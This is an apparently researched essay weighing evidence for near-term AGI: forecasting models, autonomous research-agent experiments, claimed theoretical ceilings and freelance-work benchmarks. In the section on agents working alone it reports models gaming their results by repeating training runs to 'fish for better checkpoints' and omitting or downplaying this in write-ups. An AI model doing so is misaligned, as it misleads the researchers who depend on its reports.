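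Largely on that basis, all of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term for AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would make it AGI by almost any definition.

The forecast draws on several simple models and one complex one:

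| Method | Main assumption | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps rising at the recent pace, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Reported uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation as they have recently | Late 2027 |
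| Uplift per ECI point | Each extra ECI point brings a larger gain in research speed than the last, and this gain keeps rising steadily | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software feedback is strong enough to accelerate without more chips | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures model | The group's full model is right in those runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

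Most of the simple models do not include research feedback. They extend the recent pace or a recent trend in automation, and still mostly give dates in 2027. So the forecast requires the recent pace to last about another year and the forecasters to have set the threshold for a superhuman researcher in roughly the right place, but it does not require λ/β to be above 1. Davidson's model is the exception, because it assumes the strong form of feedback from the start.

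As with the group's August forecasts, the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. In this case, that is also because several of the methods use Anthropic's own figures, including staff reports.

Less than three months earlier, the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was below 4% in the group's full model with the settings of Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster. At the time, he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. To get the February 2027 date, Lifland and colleagues kept the old model and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's settings, that would leave fewer than 4% of the runs.

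This procedure treats 1.7 as an observed fact, but METR said it would not be surprised if the speed-up from all causes combined were closer to 1.3. Someone who trusted the old model should have suspected that METR's estimate was too high and changed their forecast by less. Anyone who trusted METR instead should have doubted the model, and if the model is wrong, its few surviving runs are a poor guide to what happens next. The forecasters looked for reasons the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

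The result also depends on which of METR's figures is used. Taking 80% of the speed-up for all developers, 1.4, gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.3. That is at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Adding just one earlier data point, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, makes the filtered model's forecast later, because it implies the effect of AI has grown more slowly than in most of the surviving runs.

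METR's assessment is a good reason to move a forecast earlier, but the precise dates in 2027 depend on much more, especially on AI acquiring the judgement to run research by itself.

### What happens when agents work alone

Two experiments in 2026 tested this ability directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. In the human method, which neither model had seen, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access.

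Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol could look up. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. A researcher who has to check every result carefully loses some of the time the agent saved.

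Newer models had probably read about the human method during training but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 could not match the result even when given the original paper. So the models had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with ideas.

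Epoch AI tested only one invention, which had a measurable score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended problems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and chips for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

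The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them based on tests with small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, though they finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

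The authors knew they were grading AI, and two papers are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

These results are compatible with METR's. A researcher who chooses the question, hands the engineering to agents and discards their bad ideas can work much faster than before, even if the agents would fail on their own. But the work people still do limits the gain. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people had to do the last tenth, research could go at most ten times as fast. The growth equation's assumption that research input rises in proportion to A holds only once AI can do that last tenth too.

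The 2027 forecasts are harder to reconcile with the experiments, because a superhuman AI researcher must be good at the things these agents did badly. The tested models were not the latest, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on the task than those of a year earlier would have. But AI improved very quickly at coding partly because a machine can check code, and nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a research question was worth asking.

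### Whether feedback can make up for scarce chips

If growth in training compute fell from fourfold to 50% a year, software efficiency would have to grow eightfold a year to keep effective compute growing twelvefold, which is 1.9 times its present pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates that software progress at Anthropic has already sped up by about that much or more. If so, AI could in principle offset the whole slowdown expected around 2030 without speeding up research any more than it does today.

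But a shortage of chips would affect experiments as well as training. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, slower growth in compute for experiments slows algorithmic progress in proportion, and adding a million AI researchers wouldn't change that if they all had to wait for the same chips. They could make up for it only by choosing more informative experiments.

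## Hard ceilings and what it means that none has been found

A hard ceiling would remain however many chips a company bought, unlike a chip shortage, which ends when more chips are made. Premise 3 is that nobody has found such a ceiling below human level.

A ceiling on AI could come from the laws of physics, from certain theorems of mathematics, or from the methods that developers use today. The first two limit every computer, but a new method could get round the third kind of limit. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, includes examples of all three. But many of the results it lists concern whether people can explain, predict or contain an AI system, and these don't limit how capable the system can become.

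A quick check disposes of several other candidates. If a limit applies equally to people, it cannot keep AI below human level.

### What the brain proves

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. If it works by physical processes alone, its existence shows that the laws of physics allow general intelligence. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny that the mind is physical or argue that the brain relies on processes that no computer can reproduce.

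The brain also gives a rough idea of how much computing power is enough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating this amount. The method he trusts most counts the calculations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Another method starts from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.

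A third method gets an upper bound from the brain's energy supply. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ calculations a second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%. He calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field without a consensus. A single H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so by his central estimate it has the raw speed of one brain, and the Colossus 2 data centre already has that of more than a million.

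Raw speed is not enough, because Carlsmith's figure also assumes enough memory and "the right software, which may be very hard to create". AI developers create this software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ calculations to label one picture and took a billion times as many to train.

At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. xAI used 500 times as many to train Grok 4 and did not get AGI. Either the estimate is far too low, or brains learn much more efficiently than today's models, perhaps because evolution has already built in much of what they need. Developers can't tell from the brain's existence which method would close that gap, what it would cost or when anyone will find it. Carlsmith says his estimates do not imply human-level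 AI any time soon.

### How far away the physical limits are

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out how fast any computer could possibly run. To perform a logical operation, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which gets shorter as the system's energy rises. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

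2E / (πħ)

operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant.

Lloyd applied the formula to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop with a volume of one litre. If all its mass went into computing, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its volume limits its memory to about 10³¹ bits.

Nobody is likely to build this laptop, because its memory would be a plasma at around a billion degrees and removing its errors would take about as much power as the sun gives off. Lloyd also considered ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, and got about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This is still 10²⁵ times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

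Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach the same conclusion by considering when the limit would be reached. They cite Lloyd's calculation that computing power could not go on doubling every 18 months past 2250, which is much too late to affect forecasts of AGI. Today's chip technology will reach its own physical limits far sooner, but the brain is evidence that more efficient hardware is possible. An H100 chip, with its cooling and other equipment, uses about 85 times as much power as a brain, though the two may compute at the same speed.

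### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

Mathematical limits are harder to dismiss, because a theorem applies to every machine that meets its conditions, including ones nobody has invented yet. The best-known argument of this kind starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems.

For any such system S that can express enough arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence that in effect reads "this sentence is not provable in S". If S proved this sentence, it would prove something false. So if S is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, the sentence is unprovable in S and therefore true.

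In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that every machine is an instance of a formal system, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a sentence that the machine cannot prove but that people can see is true. He concluded that "no machine can be a complete or adequate model of the mind". Adding the sentence as an axiom doesn't help, because that creates a different machine with its own unprovable sentence.

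The argument does not justify its claim that people can "see" that the sentence is true. The sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. To do better than a machine that reasons exactly as they do, people would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* records Lucas's reply that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", since people drop a contradiction once they notice it. That may be a good reason to believe that people are roughly consistent, but the argument works only if they know that they are consistent.

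Other critics attacked different steps. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires a full understanding of the system. If the human mind runs on a very complicated system, people may never understand it well enough to write down its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so without contradiction, but that doesn't make his mind inferior to theirs.

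Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave a new version in 1994. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. She can therefore add the statement "I am F" to F and trust the enlarged system, so she knows that its Gödel sentence is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, which contradicts the assumption that it captures everything she can work out. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures human reasoning, and he suggested that quantum processes in the brain explain the difference.

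David Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is the claim that mathematicians know their own reasoning to be sound. There is some historical support for his view. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and no one found the error for eleven years. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes and that only "unassailable" truths count, but Drew McDermott found that term far too vague.

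Gödel concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. His theorem leaves both possibilities open. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, agrees that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse".

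Even a sound version would barely weaken premise 3. Lucas claimed only that a mind is better than a given machine at recognising the truth of one peculiar sentence about that machine. AGI has to do cognitive tasks as well as skilled people, and hardly any of those tasks depend on such a sentence. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness to language models that work with proof checkers, and grants that human reasoning has the same limit if it is also a finite system. This limit therefore fails the quick check.

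### A proof that AGI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more direct attempt to establish a hard ceiling in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with human-level ability can exist in principle, but they deny that anyone can find it in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with far better conditions than any real company. Dr Ingenia can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The goal is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves slightly more like a person than random choice would. Let B be the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The program A succeeds if

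Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of random choice, and n is the length of a situation's description. The required margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

The proof works by contradiction and uses an earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara. He studied the problem of looking at example inputs with yes-or-no answers and deciding whether some short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, even when one of the two cases is guaranteed to hold.

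If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, one could use it to solve Hirahara's puzzle by running it on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance on fresh ones. Since nobody can solve the puzzle efficiently, no such method can exist.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe that the time needed to solve such problems grows faster than any power of their size. Growth of that kind can put a problem beyond the reach of any computer. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that the whole universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. Trying every combination of just 400 yes-or-no choices would take at least that many.

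Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They also rule out building such a mind piece by piece, because efficiently making the parts and putting them together would be an efficient way of making the whole.

### What the proof leaves out

In a published reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds that the proof solves a different problem from the one described. Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour in the story, but in the proof they can come from any source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists had known in rough outline since the 1980s. It uses nothing specific to human behaviour, which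 is only one of those sources.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. You can replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable, though neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

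A family of problems can be intractable even though many of its members are easy. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess), and a learning method can have built-in assumptions that suit that structure. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn especially well from photographs because their design fits the way images are organised.

The "no free lunch" theorems, which the 2021 survey also covers, also do not rule out AGI. They show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all conceivable problems, but nobody needs AI to solve all of those. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, so at least one kind of learner has suitable built-in assumptions. Finding those assumptions could still be very hard for an engineer.

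To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that behaviour of that kind is hard to learn. One possible route starts from people's ability to carry out any algorithm, including those, such as encryption, whose results are designed to be unpredictable. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this. If the training data include the written steps, learning becomes easier, and if the data omit them, the problem is no longer natural.

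The theorem rules out even a small advantage over chance, which also makes it hard to reconcile with existing AI. Writing the next word of a text is a human behaviour, and language models predict it far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues expect objections like this and reply that AI looks human only until somebody tests it rigorously. But a system can make many errors in rigorous tests and still do better than chance, so this reply doesn't resolve the conflict. A better defence is that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so success at any fixed size cannot refute it. That also means the theorem doesn't rule out success in situations of the size people actually face.

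Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. They are right about this, because a proof would require a procedure that will find AGI in a realistic time, and AI companies have not shown that they have one.

### What a transformer can compute

Results about the transformer are more specific and easier to apply. A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Within each layer it processes all the tokens at once, so developers can spread training over thousands of chips. But one pass contains only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, whose 2023 work Shah and colleagues cite, call this the parallelism trade-off.

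Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then rearranges the cups a thousand times. A player can follow the ball by updating its position after each move. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is correct, every transformer will fail to do this in a single pass at some sequence length, though bigger models can handle longer sequences. People can follow the ball for as long as they stay awake, so this limit, unlike Gödel's, doesn't also apply to them.

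Step-by-step reasoning removes this limit. The model can write down where the ball is after each move, and each new token starts another pass that can use the output of earlier passes. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens, about as many as o1 could use productively, can perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence. With enough tokens and memory, it could in principle follow any written procedure, much as a person does with pencil and paper.

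Measurements fit this account. GPT-5.5 can answer only three-minute questions without written reasoning, while the best models can complete week-long tasks with it, though those models could also use tools.

These results concern what a network could compute with ideal settings, which training may never find. Shah and colleagues still thought in 2025 that reasoning powerful enough to change a model's basic concepts while it runs might require a significantly different architecture. If they are right, the transformer has a ceiling, though nobody has shown whether it lies below human level.

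### DeepMind's case against a human ceiling

In the same paper, Shah and colleagues make the most explicit published case that AI will not stop at human level. Their case consists of three claims.

The first is that AI has already far surpassed people at several tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. By 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. With that difference, the program should score about 98.8% of the points against him. Shah and colleagues also mention Go, shogi and protein structure prediction.

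The success of Go programs against people refutes the idea that human ability is a natural limit for machines in general. Later programs surpassed people by playing only against themselves, which also answers the common suspicion that a system trained on human examples can never outperform the people it learned from. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so success at it is weak evidence about work that has neither.

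The second claim is that AI systems are becoming more general. Deep Blue could only play chess. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, and o1 performed strongly in programming, mathematics and science. Shah and colleagues infer that superhuman ability will spread to more and more tasks. The trend is real, but systems can become more general for years and still lack the abilities that many jobs require.

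For the third claim, they looked for principled arguments that AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable people and found none, though they don't say where they looked. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal" and accept that such arguments may exist.

### When a failed search is evidence

How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed if the thing was there. A glance into a kitchen is enough to rule out an elephant, but it is very weak evidence that there are no fleas.

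Let q be the probability, before anyone looks, that there is a ceiling below human level. Let s be the probability that such a ceiling would have shown by now. The chance that a ceiling exists and has stayed hidden is then q(1 − s). The chance that there is no ceiling is 1 − q, and in that case there is nothing to find. Adding the two gives 1 − qs, the total probability of finding nothing. After a failed search, the probability of a ceiling is therefore

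q(1 − s) / (1 − qs).

| Probability of a ceiling before the search (q) | After, if s = 0.2 | After, if s = 0.5 | After, if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 44% |

Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a hard ceiling exists should lower that to 44% after none is found, if the search had only a 20% chance of revealing one (s = 0.2), and to 17% if it had an 80% chance (s = 0.8). The starting point matters just as much. Someone who starts at 80% with s = 0.8 also ends at 44%, the same as someone who starts at 50% with s = 0.2.

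People who disagree about premise 3 may therefore agree that nobody has found a ceiling but differ over how plausible one was to begin with, or how easy it would have been to detect.

### How visible a ceiling would be

The value of s hardly matters for a physical limit, because the brain already makes q close to zero. The same is true of a mathematical limit on all computers, unless the brain does something that no computer can. Most of the remaining probability is on limits of current methods, which theory or measurement could reveal.

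Theory is the less reliable way to detect a ceiling. Researchers can sometimes prove what a network can compute, but they have no theory that predicts what a large network will learn from a given body of data. There could easily be a ceiling on what training can achieve that no one can derive, so s should be low on this evidence alone.

Performance data can reliably reveal a ceiling only when models are near it, because the early part of an S-curve shows little sign that growth will level off. In mathematics and coding, frontier models already match or beat most experts on many tasks, so a ceiling far below human level would already have shown up there. In long, ill-defined work, they are still well short of skilled people, and the data might not show a ceiling even if it were slightly above their present level.

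Suppose that s is 0.95 for the first kind of task and 0.3 for the second, and that q is 50% for both. The probability of a ceiling falls to about 5% for the first and only to 41% for the second. These inputs are guesses, but the difference matters because AGI has to do almost all cognitive tasks, so a ceiling on one important group would prevent it.

The searchers' motives also matter. Shah and colleagues work for DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, so readers might wonder how hard they looked for a ceiling. Lucas, Penrose, and van Rooij and colleagues wanted to show that machines could not match people, and they tried seriously to prove it. The failure of their arguments is better evidence against a hard ceiling than DeepMind's search, but they all looked for general proofs and would probably have missed a limit specific to one training method.

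### Barriers that AI has already passed

Experts have repeatedly reported ceilings that weren't there, which the formula assumes never happens. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone can tell that the object will move with the table, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could say what would happen to the object fairly consistently within a few months, and GPT-4 did so easily.

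The reason LeCun gave for his prediction was wrong. Even if no text states the fact outright, a model can evidently infer it from many texts about other things. The example refutes his claim about that fact, but it doesn't show that text can teach everything people learn by handling objects.

80,000 Hours gives other cases. In the 2010s, many researchers thought that solving Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, required true understanding. GPT-4 could solve them. Before 2023, using reinforcement learning to train models to reason didn't seem to work, because a mistake at any step tended to ruin the whole chain of reasoning. A year later, this kind of training was the main new source of progress.

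In physics, the Nobel laureate Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Shah and colleagues recount that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction days later.

Each barrier that AI passes rules out a ceiling at that level, though not one higher up. Each mistaken prediction of a barrier is also a reason to put less weight on the next prediction, especially if both rely on intuitions about what text could never teach. But these mistakes don't justify ignoring all such predictions. 80,000 Hours picked its examples to show sceptics being wrong, so we can't tell from them how often sceptics have been right.

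### Arguing from ignorance

Critics can call premise 3 an appeal to ignorance, the fallacy of treating a claim as true because nobody has proved it false. The objection is fair when someone argues that AGI must be possible with current methods because nobody has proved otherwise, since nobody has proved that those methods will work either.

A failed search for a ceiling is evidence against one if the search had a real chance of finding it. A doctor who sees no fracture on an X-ray has reason to doubt there is one, because an X-ray would usually show it. But under the formula, if s is zero, the probability of a ceiling stays at q, however often people repeat that nobody has found one.

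Even a very thorough search for a ceiling would not establish when AI will reach human level. If the search cut the probability of a ceiling to 5%, the other 95% would include futures in which AI reaches human level in 2029 and futures in which it takes until 2150. Favouring the early dates requires evidence that present methods are leading to AGI.

### Climbing trees to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating an early success as the first part of a continuous path to the final goal. A monkey that climbs a tree is closer to the moon, but it has made no progress towards landing there. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point about language models in 2020, in a passage that van Rooij and colleagues quote. They accepted that AI was advancing fast but asked "whether the hill we are climbing so rapidly is the right hill".

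This objection doesn't require a ceiling on intelligence in general. The monkey can climb no higher than the top of the tree, even though it has found no barrier between the tree and the moon and physics allows the trip.

One reply is that AI has already passed several apparent limits, most recently through reinforcement learning. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that AI has only moved to taller trees. But unlike a rocket, which doesn't build on tree-climbing, the new methods built on the old ones, since reinforcement learning needs a capable pretrained model to start from.

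The analogy of a monkey climbing trees to reach the moon also assumes that the goal is very far away. The tallest trees are about 100 metres high and the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a monkey at the top of one has covered less than a millionth of the distance. No comparable figure exists for AI, because neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor the time horizon measures distance to AGI. Saying that AI is still far from AGI, or that it is already close, therefore assumes the answer.

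The better reply to Dreyfus's objection is evidence that AI's gains extend beyond the subjects its developers train it on. According to 80,000 Hours, o1 also improved at legal reasoning, although OpenAI did not appear to have trained it specifically for that. One would expect such gains if progress were leading toward AGI, but not if AI were only getting better at narrow tests. One example cannot establish how far these gains extend, and Dreyfus's objection still applies to any ability that does not improve along with the measured ones.

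### A path as well as an open door

Knowing of no barrier to AGI is much weaker than knowing a path to it. A known path would consist of steps that developers can describe, with some reason to think that each will work and that the last one ends at AGI. The sun shows that fusion can release energy, just as the brain shows that matter can think, yet engineers spent more than half a century trying to build a commercial fusion plant without succeeding. They understood the basic physics and knew of no law against it, but they lacked a method that worked at a bearable cost.

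Past results suggest that spending more on reinforcement learning will bring further gains on tasks where the output can be checked quickly. For other tasks, AI developers have promising ideas, such as using one AI to grade another, but no comparable record to extrapolate from.

If current methods have a ceiling below human level, it might only delay progress, because researchers could look for other methods. The length of the delay would depend on how developed the alternatives were. Shah and colleagues know of none that comes close to competing with the present approach. They also expect its success to keep drawing money and researchers away from alternatives, although rising costs could eventually push investors to look elsewhere. A company that hit a ceiling in 2029 might therefore have to start from ideas that few people had worked on for a decade.

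## From measured tasks to general ability

If current methods have an undiscovered limit, it is most likely to be in long, ill-defined work. Premise 4 is that AI will get good at this work too, but GPT-6 Astra's results give reason to doubt it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It scored 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance jobs, according to the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

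### Why checkable tasks come first

Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best on tasks where a machine can check the result, because both require judging work thousands of times. A business strategy, by contrast, may take a year to evaluate. The tasks that are easiest for researchers to measure are therefore also the easiest for developers to train models on, so benchmark scores can rise much faster than ability at everything else. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes that sets of short questions are popular because they are cheap to run, although a high score doesn't mean that a model can guide a person through a complex experiment.

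Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that AI needs more than checkable results to learn a task quickly. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he notes that AI has been slower to learn to use a computer than to write code, even though anyone can see whether an agent ordered the right item. He says this is because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and see which attempts work, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

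Developers can get around this by building copies of websites, and Patel expected AI to get much better at computer use once it could build those copies itself. Claude Fable 5.2 already scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a computer-use benchmark. But nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times to find out which decision won it. Because models need so many examples to learn from, Patel expects slow progress wherever developers can't build a simulator.

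### Work that depends on context

80,000 Hours thinks the best argument against AGI by 2030 is that AI will master well-defined tasks but not the rest of most jobs. Software engineers, for example, spend much of their time working out what to build, coordinating with colleagues and learning a large codebase. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long, so the engineer works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the engineer would work only twice as fast.

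If premise 4 failed in this way, premise 2 would also be weaker, because revenue would stop growing once AI had automated the checkable work and cheaper open models had caught up.

A 2025 experiment by METR gives some idea of how much context speeds up work. Outside contractors with the right skills took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers on tasks the engineers had done in the ordinary course of their work. The people whose times define METR's horizons also lack this context, so a three-hour task on METR's scale might take 10 to 36 minutes for an employee who already knows the code. The difference should shrink for longer tasks, because a newcomer on a month-long project learns the code along the way.

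### Learning on the job

Patel's best-known objection is that language models don't do this kind of learning. He first set it out in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), arguing that large companies get little humanlike labour from these models because the models lack basic abilities, not because managers are old-fashioned. A new employee may be of little use for six months and then become valuable by learning how the organisation works. A model starts every session with the same parameters. It can use the text in its context window, which is all it can take into account at once, but keeps none of it when the session ends.

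Patel called this a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Two months later, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed current systems' inability to keep updating their parameters among their biggest weaknesses.

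In the newest version of his argument, Patel takes seriously the optimists' reply that a model's parameters might never need to change if its context window could hold six months of work. The AI newsletter Interconnects similarly argued that the problem is giving models the right information rather than teaching them to learn.

Memory is one difficulty with this. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, but only 0.075 bits in its parameters for each token it was trained on. An hour of video comes to about a million tokens, so keeping 1,000 hours of a worker's screen in context, or roughly six months of work, would take 320 terabytes. Newer designs compress this memory, and Patel doesn't think network design is the main obstacle.

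Changing the parameters is harder because it takes far more examples than one job provides. The coding tool Cursor has a model that learns from its users, but it uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn a single skill.

Patel describes two possible solutions. In the first, on-policy self-distillation, the developer takes a model that has built up a long context on a job and trains a fresh copy to make the same predictions without that context. This needs no automatic check of the result. In the second, which he calls "dreaming" and considers much more speculative, a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work alongside someone for a week, get their approval, and keep what it had learned.

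Patel is therefore now describing a missing step for which researchers have candidate methods, rather than a hard limit. He disagrees with Anthropic's staff mostly about when one of those methods will work.

AI models have become much better at learning within a session. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that players have to figure out for themselves. R&D World reports that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

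Better handling of memory, with no change to the model, raised the result from 62.7% to 99.9%, which supports the view in Interconnects. But a game is a limited environment with a definite way to win. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but still expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

### Freelance jobs

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best available test of whether AI's gains extend to work that no machine can grade. It contains 240 finished projects, mostly bought from freelancers, each with its original brief and files. The projects cover 23 types of work, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority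 whether a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and one house looked different from one picture to the next.

| Results published | Model | Projects passed |
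|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of this rise. For the mid-2026 results, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The agents would have scored lower with less help.

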